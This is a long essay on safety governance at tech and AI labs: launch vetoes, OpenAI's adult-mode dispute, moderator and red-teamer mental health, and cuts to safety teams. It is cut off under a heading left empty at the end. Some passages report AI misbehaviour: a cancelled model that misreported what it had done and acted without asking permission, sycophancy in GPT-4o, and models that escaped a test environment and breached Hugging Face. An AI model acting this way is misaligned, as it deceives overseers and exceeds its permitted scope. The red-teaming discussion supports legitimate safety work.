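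The clearest evidence that OpenAI's reviews can now stop a launch came in September 2026. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the company dropped a model it had planned to release in October. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. In early 2025, OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress, so blocking a launch over the results was a change.

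### The dispute over adult mode

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. OpenAI had banned developers from using its models for adult content since 2021, after its staff argued about Replika, a companion app whose users often fell in love with their chatbots.

Altman wanted to "treat adult users like adults", and was confident that OpenAI could keep minors out. When people criticised the plan to allow erotica, he replied that the company wasn't the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). His argument has some force, since a ban on legal erotica treats adults like children, but it depends on the age check keeping minors out.

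OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with AI instead of checking their identity documents. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate would have let in around 12 million of them.

OpenAI's advisers on well-being unanimously opposed its plan for an erotic ChatGPT, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes further objections. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the project served OpenAI's mission, and some investors thought the profit would be too small to justify the risk to the company's reputation.

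OpenAI postponed the launch of ChatGPT's adult content option twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, saying it first wanted long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment. The option still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

In January, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. She had opposed adult mode and questioned the company's safeguards against child exploitation. TechSpot, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that the decision was unrelated to any issues she had raised. Beiermeister denies the discrimination claim, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

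Outsiders can't tell whose account is true, and Beiermeister's objections to adult mode could be right whatever the reason for her dismissal. But employees who know only that she opposed a launch and then lost her job may keep quiet about the next one. A lab could reassure them by having its board, or an outside investigator, review the dismissal of anyone who had recently objected to a launch.

It's also unclear whose objections stopped adult mode. Work on it had continued despite the advisers' opposition, and The Next Web suggests that investors' objections may have been decisive. A safety team can't rely on investors to object next time, especially if the product is profitable.

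### Advice, sign-offs and vetoes

Advice is the weakest form of influence. It is quick, and experts can be frank when they aren't responsible for the decision, but managers can go ahead regardless, as OpenAI did with the testers of GPT-4o. Even for catastrophic risks, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a Safety Advisory Group make recommendations that the company's leaders can approve or reject. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

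Carozza and Nossel (2025) warn in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that consulting experts can become "window dressing". They note that OpenAI calls its mental health council "non-binding", and that all but one of its members are based in North America, though people use the company's products in more than 150 countries. Carozza and Nossel sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they have an interest in promoting outside oversight, but their criticism seems fair. A lab can make advice harder to ignore by requiring anyone who rejects it to explain why in writing before the launch.

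If the lab requires a sign-off, the launch has to wait until a named person approves it. Safety staff then hear about the product before it launches, and the lab has a record of who accepted the risk. Product teams can get around the sign-off by calling a launch minor. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle" and didn't announce it, but later concluded that no launch is small.

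A sign-off can also cover the wrong risks. In April 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch dealt mostly with malicious users, but a flattering model was most dangerous to people who trusted it. Safety staff who report to the head of the product may also find it difficult to refuse a sign-off.

A veto is stronger, because the product's managers can't overrule it. It is most valuable when the evidence is limited but the harm could be serious, as when the testers thought GPT-4o felt off. In the cases described here, neither Facebook's nor OpenAI's safety staff made the final decision.

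The main argument against a veto is that its holder may give too little weight to the harm caused by delay. A new version can be safer than the old one. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, so a long delay would have left people with the worse model. Delay can also put a lab at a disadvantage to its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on its models in August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down.

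A company can get around a veto by replacing the person who holds it, so only the board should be able to remove that person. The veto also has to cover products already in use, because a reviewer who could only block launches might have stopped HH but could have done nothing about GG.

### Limits on growth experiments

A lab can also set guardrail limits on how much a safety metric may worsen before a growth experiment has to stop. It sets them before seeing the results, when nobody yet has a successful experiment to defend. Safety staff then don't have to win the same argument at every launch.

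The limits work only if the experiment is large enough to detect the harm. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a lab with the same rate decides that no change may raise it by more than a tenth, then runs a test with 50,000 users in each group. It should expect about 35 people in each group to show these signs. Even if the test finds no difference between the groups, the margin of error is about 0.033 percentage points, so the new version could have raised the rate by almost half.

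The number of users needed in each group is roughly:

n = 1.96² × 2p / d²

Here p is the usual rate and d is the largest increase the lab will accept. With p at 0.0007 and d at 0.00007, n is about 1.1 million. A lab with a billion users can run a test that large, but the test would expose many people to a version that might harm them. The lab should therefore start with a small test and expand it in stages, stopping if there are signs of trouble.

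The product team should have to show that any increase in harm is below the limit. If it only has to report that it found no significant increase, it can pass by running a small test.

The harm from many small changes can also add up. If ten experiments each raise a harm by 1% and all of them pass, the harm rises by 10.5% in total. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, since each change in the April update had looked beneficial by itself. A lab can detect cumulative harm by keeping a random group of users on the old version for several months, then comparing them with everyone else. The group should still get fixes for known safety faults.

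Someone can always loosen the limit. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over its introduction of ads, doubted that the company would keep its promise that ads wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers. Tech Brew quotes her warning that OpenAI was building an economic engine with "strong incentives to override its own rules". A lab should therefore require the same approval to loosen a limit as to launch a product that breaks it.

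### Who the safety team answers to

Safety staff can object more freely if someone outside the product team decides their pay and promotion. A separate reporting line also lets them take bad news to senior managers without going through the people whose launch they want to delay. But safety staff who have too little contact with the product team may hear about a product late, when changing it is expensive.

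Direct access to the chief executive isn't enough either. Stepanov put her team's case to Zuckerberg, and he still gave priority to MSI. At most companies, the growth and safety teams both ultimately answer to the chief executive, so the safety team's reporting line has to reach the board to protect anyone from the chief executive's own plans. A reorganisation can also break that line. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which the company disputes.

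In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for cancelling the model but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Until someone else has that power, a lab probably needs a combination of these methods. It can use fixed limits for harms it can measure, such as signs of distress in conversations, but for those it can't yet measure, it needs a person with a veto that only the board can overrule, in writing.

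### Questions to ask about a launch review

Almost any company can produce a diagram that shows safety staff approving its launches. Someone who wants to know whether their approval matters could ask:

- How many launches has the review delayed, changed or stopped, and out of how many? Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes one delay, for extra safety testing. The company released the model that September with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). But Tech Brew counted more than 20 OpenAI model updates in a single year, so a few examples don't show how often the review makes a difference.
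- Has it ever stopped something that users liked in an A/B test? Any review can block a product that does badly on everything.
- Does the review start before the company has announced the product? Altman announced adult mode before the age check worked, which made it more embarrassing to withdraw. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* now argues for written safety evidence before a major training run continues, long before there is a product to announce.
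- When did managers last launch something against the reviewers' advice, and who signed the decision? If nobody can say, the company probably doesn't keep records.
- What are the people who objected to past launches doing now?
- Can the reviewers withdraw a product that is already in use, and can they do it on a Sunday?
- Has the company ever accepted fewer users or less activity as the price of a safety improvement?

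## Protecting staff who work with harmful material

Safety staff have to deal with what users do with a product even if they had no power to stop its launch. Moderators watch violent videos, investigators read messages from people who abuse children, and red-teamers write the requests that abusers might send. Some of these workers become ill. To prevent this, a company has to know the cause, because a therapist may help a moderator who can't forget a video but can't make the work less dull.

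### Four causes of strain

Disturbing content is the best-known cause of strain on moderators, but monotony contributes too. In the talk that Iyer published, Dave Willner compared moderation to watching white noise on a television in case something meaningful appears. Most posts break no rule, yet moderators have to concentrate on all of them. They often have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and may make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*.

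Moderators also have to enforce rules they disagree with. Willner says it is draining to "put on another morality", but consistent moderation requires it. The reviewers in India who removed photos of people kissing had to learn to apply an American company's idea of decency instead of their own.

Finally, staff may feel responsible for preventing harm that they lack the power to stop. Sophie Zhang was in this position when she kept reporting the network in Azerbaijan.

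The table is a rough guide to who faces what, and the groups overlap. Of the 67 people surveyed in *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 25 did at least two of moderation, labelling and red-teaming.

| | Contract moderators | Employed policy and investigation staff | Data labellers | Red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbing content | Often for most of the day | Investigators more than policy writers | Depends on the project | Yes, and they help to create it |
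| Monotony | High | Usually low | High | Lower, though rewording one request fifty times is dull |
| Rules they disagree with | Common, with little chance to object | Common, but they can argue for a change | Common, through labelling instructions | Less common; they may have to act against their own morals instead |
| Responsibility without power | Some, when a case needs more than removal | Often the main strain | Low, as they rarely learn how companies use the labels | Some, when developers don't fix what they find |

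### What studies of moderators found

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports two of the more careful studies. The first surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors and were recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The second followed 45 people in the United States for three months. Some were moderators, and the rest were data labellers or technical support workers who didn't expect to see much graphic material. Trained evaluators interviewed the American participants and gave them questionnaires.

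In both studies, about 26% of the moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Between 42% and 49% probably had depression, and more than two-thirds had at least moderate physical symptoms, such as headaches or stomach trouble. Gauthier and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4% of people exposed to a potentially traumatic event develop PTSD, though the comparison is rough because a high questionnaire score isn't a diagnosis.

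The American interviews support the same conclusion. Moderators' PTSD symptoms were 1.5 standard deviations more severe than the comparison group's. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, the average moderator had worse symptoms than about 93% of the comparison group. Moderators were also about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder.

But these American figures are imprecise. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 19 moderators, five of them with probable PTSD, so one more case would have raised the rate from 26% to 32%. Selection may also have affected both studies. People who were struggling may have been more likely to join a study of mental health, while the worst affected may already have quit.

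The amount of disturbing material moderators saw only partly explained their symptoms. Moderators with more negative thoughts, more stress in their lives and a habit of avoiding problems had worse symptoms at the time and three months later. Those who thought their workplace cared little about well-being were more depressed, though depression can also make a workplace seem worse.

Surveys of distress among moderators can give very different figures. Gauthier and colleagues cite a survey by Spence and colleagues in which 53% of 167 moderators had a clinical level of distress. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) also cites a survey by Spence and colleagues, but reports moderate to severe distress in 93.1% of 188 moderators. Different cut-offs for distress could account for much of the gap, so a company that surveys its own staff should choose a cut-off beforehand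 and keep it.

Many moderators don't stay long. Willner says people in Airbnb's outsourced trust and safety teams lasted about nine months on average. At that rate, a team of 900 has to hire about 1,200 people a year. Some surely leave because of what they see, but Willner blames much of the turnover on poor pay and demoralising work, which people leave when they find something better.

The American comparison group suggests that whether data labelling is harmful depends on what people have to label. Those who label violent or abusive text face much the same material as moderators, often with less help. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) points out that crowdworkers, who do small tasks through online marketplaces, rarely have a human resources department or counselling to turn to.

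Labs also have a selfish reason to care about this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that strain could plausibly change how people judge a model's answers, and those judgements are used to train the model. A labeller who has read 300 violent texts might rate the next one as mild. The paper proposes an audit to test whether this happens. One moderator in the AURA study said that becoming hardened to harmful content could cloud a person's judgement.

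### Lawsuits in the United States and Kenya

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual recognises that repeated exposure to traumatic material at work can cause PTSD. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) reports that moderators have used this to support lawsuits against their employers.

Selena Scola, who had moderated Facebook posts for a contractor, sued Facebook in 2018. In 2020, the company agreed to pay $52 million to settle Scola v. Facebook, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered more than 11,000 current and former moderators in four states, an average of less than $5,000 each before legal fees, though people with a diagnosis could claim more. Facebook also agreed to changes at its contractors, including access to counselling and tools to mute videos or show them in black and white. Because the parties settled,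 no court decided whether the work had caused the moderators' illnesses.

In Kenya, former Facebook moderators have sued Meta and its contractors over their working conditions and dismissals. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but the Court of Appeal let the cases go ahead in 2024. Later that year, the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports in which doctors diagnosed more than 140 of the moderators with PTSD. The doctors had examined people who were already suing, so the reports can't show how common PTSD is among all Kenyan moderators. Still, with so many diagnoses, it is hard to attribute the problem to a few unusually sensitive employees.

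OpenAI used the same kind of labour. The journalist Billy Perrigo reported in 2023 that workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Kenya, had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence to help OpenAI train a classifier to recognise them. *Queering the Audits* (2026) cites his reporting that the labellers earned less than $2 an hour and had inadequate psychological support. Sama had also employed some of the Facebook moderators who went to court, so OpenAI adopted a platform's labour arrangements as well as its method of training classifiers.

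### Policy staff and investigators

Employees in policy and investigations usually have better pay and more control over their day. Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 people, mostly managers and other mid-level staff. The researchers didn't ask about trauma, but interviewees brought up constant alertness, isolation and despair.

Many of them found the decisions harder than the images. One investigator described getting six cases a day and having to work out which person was in the most danger. Another interviewee said, "You don't unplug from Trust & Safety." Some spoke of the risk of threats and harassment, and one said that she and most of her team worked under false names. Staff in India found it hard to reach the American executives who made the decisions, because their working days overlapped by only three or four hours.

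Two other recent studies describe similar pressures. Moran and colleagues, whose work Shulruff and Menking summarise, interviewed 20 professionals from gaming, marketplace and AI companies and found that extreme content, insecure jobs and public misunderstanding together harmed workers' well-being. Blackwell ran workshops with 33 people who work on moderation inside and outside companies, and found that individual workers felt overburdened and cut off from their closest peers.

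None of this evidence shows how common serious illness is among employed staff. The samples are small, and all but two of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees still worked in trust and safety or a closely related field, so the study mostly leaves out people who had to stop. Many interviewees loved the job. One woman objected to managers' concern that moderation would be too much for people with a history of mental illness, because she felt her own experience helped her cope with graphic material. A company that excludes such people for their own good may lose some of its best staff.

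Counselling can't do much for an investigator who has found a serious threat and can't get anyone to act on it. Giving each finding a named owner and a deadline, so it doesn't stall, would help more.

### Why red-teaming is different

Red-teamers, unlike moderators, have to help make the harmful material they judge. Gillespie and colleagues describe how a tester may have to play, say, a harasser or a sex trafficker, invent a plan that person might follow, and then judge how harmful the model's answer is.

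Suppose a lab wants to know whether its model would help a gang lure teenagers with fake job offers. The red-teamer has to work out what would make a lonely 15-year-old trust a stranger, then ask the model to write a message that does this. If the model refuses, the red-teamer has to think of a more cunning request, and when one succeeds, they have to read a message that might really work.

Gillespie and colleagues warn that red-teaming can cause moral injury, the distress people feel when they act against their own moral code. Their essay isn't based on a study of its own. It relies partly on AURA, for which researchers surveyed 67 people in 2023, interviewed 22 and held workshops with 14. One red-teamer said they had to "dive into white supremacist blogs" to learn how people there talked. The researchers found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful text, the worse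 they could feel about themselves.

But only nine of the 67 people surveyed did any red-teaming. When the researchers showed their list of problems to workshop participants, moral injury was among those they were least likely to endorse. Only one of the 14 participants described themselves as an AI tester, so this is weak evidence against the idea, but the evidence for it isn't strong either.

Red-teamers in the survey also spent less time on harmful material, with a median of 15 hours a week, while most of the whole sample spent 30 to 40. This difference may no longer hold, since red-teaming was a new job in 2023 and several people were already nervous about the growing workload.

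Pendse and colleagues draw on other professions to argue that playing a part can do harm even when everyone knows it isn't real. Some actors have had nightmares about their characters' traumas. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a virtual woman, and weaker signs when she communicated only by text. These findings make distress among red-teamers plausible, but a brief reaction in a laboratory doesn't show that a year of the work would make someone ill. Pendse and colleagues also note that red-teamers in an early Anthropic project felt positive about their tasks.

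In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group many Koreans look down on, to get chatbots to express that prejudice. They measured the participants before and after the session. The participants reported stress and more negative thoughts about their own group, but they also felt more capable because they were protecting others like them.

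The session lasted at most two and a half hours, and the researchers had turned away seven applicants with possible trauma symptoms. A lab that asks employees to attack their own group every week, without screening them, could easily see worse effects. The lab should let employees refuse such work, even if nobody else on the team would notice the same prejudice.

### Which remedies have been tested

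**Limits on exposure.** In the AURA survey, people who worked with harmful content for more hours without a break slept worse. The correlation was 0.43, so differences in unbroken hours accounted for about 18% of the variation in sleep. This is a reason to try shorter sessions, but it doesn't prove they work, since people in worse jobs may both sleep badly and get fewer breaks. A limit on hours also won't help if the company keeps the same daily target and people work faster to meet it. One workshop participant said they would be less likely to attend a career event because it would cut into their "production hours".

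**Blurred or grey images.** Researchers have tested these more directly. *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (2018) proposed comparing blurred and unblurred images. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020), from the same research group, found that letting people unblur parts of an image could reduce its emotional impact without making them slower or less accurate. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019), an experiment with working reviewers at Google, found that greyscale helped but reviewers struggled with fully blurred images.

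Changing text seems less effective. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested a system that hid the target of a hateful comment or softened its wording. Participants liked it, but their mood and tiredness were no better than the control group's.

All these experiments measured short-term effects, so they can't show whether fewer people would develop PTSD. Moderators also disagree about these tools. One person in AURA relied on the black-and-white filter, while another needed to see the original to understand the context. The sensible policy is to make greyscale the default and let people turn it off.

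Red-teamers can't blur harmful requests that they have to write themselves. One person interviewed for AURA preferred a prepared list of prompts because it let them think, "I didn't come up with this." Practitioners in *PersonaTeaming* (2026) found that describing an attacker in the third person gave them more distance than writing as "I". Both methods are easy enough to try now, though neither is backed by evidence from a mental health trial.

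**Rotation.** Pendse and colleagues recommend giving red-teamers a mix of projects, an idea they take from research on social workers. This might relieve both distress and boredom, but they didn't test it. Moving someone from reviewing beheadings to reviewing child abuse gives them no rest, so the mix has to include harmless work, such as checking whether a model refuses too many innocent requests. Rotation also has a drawback, because it takes time to learn the coded language of an extremist group.

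**Counselling.** Everyone in the AURA survey had access to professional support such as therapy, but only 48 of 67 had used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. Users rated it 3.9 out of 5 on average. One person found the sessions a waste because they weren't allowed to discuss problems outside work, and another said that well-being sessions were "not for vendors", meaning contractors. Gillespie and colleagues warn that people who don't see the therapist may still need to, but fear for their jobs or be unable to spare the time.

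An employer that monitors its workers' mental health may create evidence against itself, which gives it a reason not to monitor them too closely. This is the main argument for counsellors who don't report to the employer. Independent counselling seems right, but the case for it rests on incentives, and none of these studies compares it with in-house counselling.

*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* tracked moderators in a resilience training programme for 18 months, twice the average stay in Airbnb's outsourced teams. In any study that long, the people who remain may be those who were coping best from the start, so an improvement in average outcomes wouldn't by itself show that training works.

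**Peer support.** Moderators who worked on child abuse material told Spence and colleagues that talking to others helped, but that they found it hard to talk to anyone except coworkers. Coworkers already understood the work, and the moderators were less afraid of upsetting them. Companies often make talking to others harder with non-disclosure agreements. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers from different labs could meet to discuss how the work feels without revealing any vulnerabilities. They also recommend "de-roling", a theatre practice in which actors deliberately leave a character behind. A red-teamer could use a separate computer profile for attacks and close it at the end of a session. The evidence for these measures comes from interviews and other professions, but they are inexpensive and carry few obvious risks as long as they are voluntary.

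**Better pay and status.** Higher pay would probably reduce turnover, which Willner attributes to people finding better jobs. Direct employment would also give contractors benefits such as sick leave. Several people in AURA wanted a career path, and some wanted to hear what their work had achieved, such as how many children it had helped to rescue. But a moderator who stays for three years sees four times as much harmful material as one who leaves after nine months, so a company that pays people more to stay also has to limit how much each of them sees.

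Automation can spare people from seeing a great deal of harmful material, especially now that a language model can apply a written policy. But *Locating Risk* (2025) observes that as companies automate routine labelling, they leave people with the more complex and sensitive cases.

Suppose ten moderators each review 1,000 posts a day, of which 50 are disturbing. Software then takes over 8,900 of the harmless posts and 100 of the disturbing ones, which leaves 1,000 posts, 400 of them disturbing:

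| | Posts per moderator per day | Disturbing posts per moderator per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000 | 50 |
| After, with all ten moderators | 100 | 40 |
| After, with one moderator | 1,000 | 400 |

Suppose ten moderators share the work equally, and new software cuts the number of disturbing posts the team sees by 20%. If the company then keeps only one moderator, that person sees eight times as many disturbing posts as before. The same thing can happen whenever software is better at clearing harmless posts than at settling disturbing ones.

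In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue that early automation may have led social media platforms to demand more speed from moderators without giving them more support. Wrong flags could also add to moderators' work. The researchers suggest that software should help red-teamers do their jobs, for example by producing variations on a prompt that an expert has written, so that the expert doesn't have to imagine the abuse again for each one.

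A lab that automates any of this work should count how many disturbing items each person sees in a week and treat a rise as a reason to keep more staff.

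## Keeping safety work going through layoffs and reorganisations

Safety staff are hard to keep when a company is cutting jobs. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees just over a week later. Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety, said his department had lost only about 15% of its people. He resigned six days later, and the department kept shrinking.

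### What the platforms cut

Twitter, which Musk renamed X, had to give exact figures to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* compares the months before and after the purchase:

| Staff worldwide | October 2022 | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
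| Moderators employed directly | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

The company kept most of its contract moderators, so it could still review posts. But it lost four-fifths of the engineers who built and updated its safety tools, which someone looking only at the overall figure of 30% would miss.

X told the regulator that it had become 20% slower to answer reports about hateful tweets and 75% slower to answer those about hateful direct messages. The obvious explanation is that it had fewer staff, though an increase in reports would also cause delays.

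The effect of the cuts on the amount of hate speech is less clear. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey et al., 2025) covers posts from the start of 2022 to June 2023. After Musk bought the platform, the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher than in the months before, and likes on hateful posts doubled. But the rise began shortly before the purchase, so the layoffs can't have started it, and the researchers don't attribute it to any particular policy.

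X was also reinstating banned users. It reported reinstating 6,103 accounts, including 194 it had suspended for hateful conduct, and said it gave none of them extra scrutiny. eSafety understands that these were only the Australian accounts, and media reports put the worldwide total above 62,000. Any of these changes could have kept hate speech high, and nobody ran an experiment to separate their effects.

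Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022 and announced another 10,000 cuts the following March, together about a quarter of its workforce. It published no breakdown like X's. CNBC's *Tech layoffs ravage the teams that fight online misinformation and hate speech* (2023) found in government filings that more than 100 of the jobs cut were related to trust, integrity and responsibility. That figure is a minimum, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta cut safety staff more deeply than other staff.

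Facebook broke up its civic integrity team, which worked on elections, in December 2020, a few weeks before rioters who had organised partly on Facebook attacked the US Capitol. Frances Haugen, who was on the team, said managers had treated the election as a danger that was now over. Guy Rosen, the vice president of integrity, replied that the company hadn't disbanded the team but had merged it into a larger one, so that methods developed for elections could help with other problems, such as health misinformation.

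Facebook had also relaxed some emergency election measures by the time of the attack, so the reorganisation may have made little difference. Rosen's figures show that the prevalence of hate speech fell by almost half over a period that includes the break-up. That is evidence against a collapse in safety work, but it doesn't show what happened to election work.

### Why companies cut these teams early

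If a safety team stops a gang's fake job offers, the people who would have lost a deposit to the scam never find out. But the team's salaries appear in every budget, and product managers remember each launch it delayed.

The damage from a staff cut also takes time to appear. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of fake job offers, and once nobody updates it, scammers' new tricks lower that rate by three percentage points a month (both numbers are invented). Out of 1,000 fake offers, the classifier misses 100 before the cut, 130 a month later and 460 after a year. The company saves the engineers' salaries from the first month, but if it has also dismissed the people who read user reports, its managers may not notice the classifier's decline for a long time.

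Safety teams can make a commercial case for themselves. *The State of Online Safety in Social Media* cites evidence from games and social networks that users take part more where they meet less harassment. This is only a correlation, and well-run services may attract users for other reasons. A safety team that wants to use this argument in a budget meeting should first test the link on its own product, while it still has the engineers to do so.

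Safety teams also tend to lose their allies in other departments. X, for example, kept only 15 of its 68 public policy staff, who can tell head office what a network of fake accounts is doing in their country. When a respected leader leaves, others may follow. After Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 and the company closed his team, a researcher who had worked closely with him resigned, citing both events as reasons.

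### OpenAI's changing safety teams

Dave Willner stepped down as OpenAI's head of trust and safety in July 2023. According to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), the company gave up looking for a successor and replaced his division with three teams. Safety Systems handled the safe release of models, Preparedness assessed their dangers, and Superalignment worked on aligning AI more intelligent than humans.

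OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the company's computing power. In May 2024, both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and the company dissolved it. Lawfare quotes Leike's complaint that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That August, Fortune (2024) reported that, by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's count, the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. At a turnover of 20% a year, a group of 30 would lose about six people in a year.

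Some of this expertise stayed in the field. Leike resigned from OpenAI in May and joined Anthropic, a competitor, the same month.

OpenAI closed Brundage's AGI Readiness team that October and its mission alignment team in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the seven members moved to other teams and that their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Gizmodo describes the team as an apparent successor to Superalignment, but according to Platformer, its job was to promote the company's mission of making AI benefit everyone. OpenAI therefore probably lost less technical safety research by closing the team than its name suggests.

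The largest change came in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety teams under its research organisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after joining OpenAI in 2021. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the reorganisation as the second such merger in less than two years.

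Chen said OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. That is a reasonable argument for putting safety staff closer to researchers, but it also supports hiring more of them or releasing models less often. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that the company wanted to weaken its safety checks, and suggested that a young industry may still be working out where those checks belong.

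OpenAI denies the Financial Times report that it disbanded its Preparedness team in July. It says research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that both sides agree on the main change, which is that separate people now handle separate risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on self-improving AI after about five months in the role.

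### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had led work on the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought the company's problem was its culture rather than a missing rule.

OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures get bigger as the models become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). One example he gave was when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

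A safety staffer who quit OpenAI wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that AI companies don't know how to do this, "but other people do".

The comparison is limited because a nuclear operator runs much the same process every day, while a lab keeps building systems whose abilities it doesn't know in advance. Some kinds of misuse also only show up when real users try them. A lab therefore can't easily avoid learning about scams by trial and error, and it can correct its mistakes there. Trial and error is much harder to defend for a model that can break out of its test environment.

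Robinson had good access to the facts, though his essay is one person's judgement. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. It had also just cancelled a model that did badly on the company's own safety tests, which is the kind of caution he wanted.

He also wrote that three and a half years made him one of the longest-serving people at the company. Growth alone could explain this. If a company doubles in size every year and nobody leaves, only about 9% of its staff will have been there that long. Whether the cause is growth or departures, few people at OpenAI can remember why an older safeguard exists.

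### How far the comparison with platforms holds

Other AI companies have made similar changes. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024) describes how Google broke up a team that reviewed its projects against its AI principles. Tech Brew (2026) reports that the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, writing of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". The same article mentions senior departures at xAI, but such departures alone aren't evidence that a lab's safety work has shrunk.

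Meta made its cuts after its revenue started to fall, and Musk said Twitter was losing millions of dollars a day. OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly when it reorganised, and The Next Web reports that revenue had passed an annual rate of $40 billion. The pressure on OpenAI comes more from competition and its planned IPO. Sam Altman had told staff to drop what he called side quests and concentrate on ChatGPT.

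A lab's safety team may struggle even if its budget is growing, because the number of users can grow faster. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. Even with no layoffs, a safety team that stayed the same size over that period would have 58% fewer staff per user.

Merging a safety team into engineering teams can also help. The Next Web notes that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit with the engineers may be able to fix a problem the same day. OpenAI still had its Preparedness team during the months when its models were active outside their test environment and nobody had caught them. In August, after the team had reportedly gone, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached the level the company calls critical.

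This suggests that people can still stop a model under the new arrangement, at least when the danger is obvious. It is weaker evidence for doubtful cases, where someone has to argue that several moderate risks add up. Facebook's merged integrity team and OpenAI's merged safety teams share a weakness in such cases, because a specialist in one risk may not see the others, and their manager also has to think about research or growth. A merged team has probably gained influence if its staff hear about products earlier and can still take a disagreement to someone who isn't responsible for the launch.

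### Protections and their record

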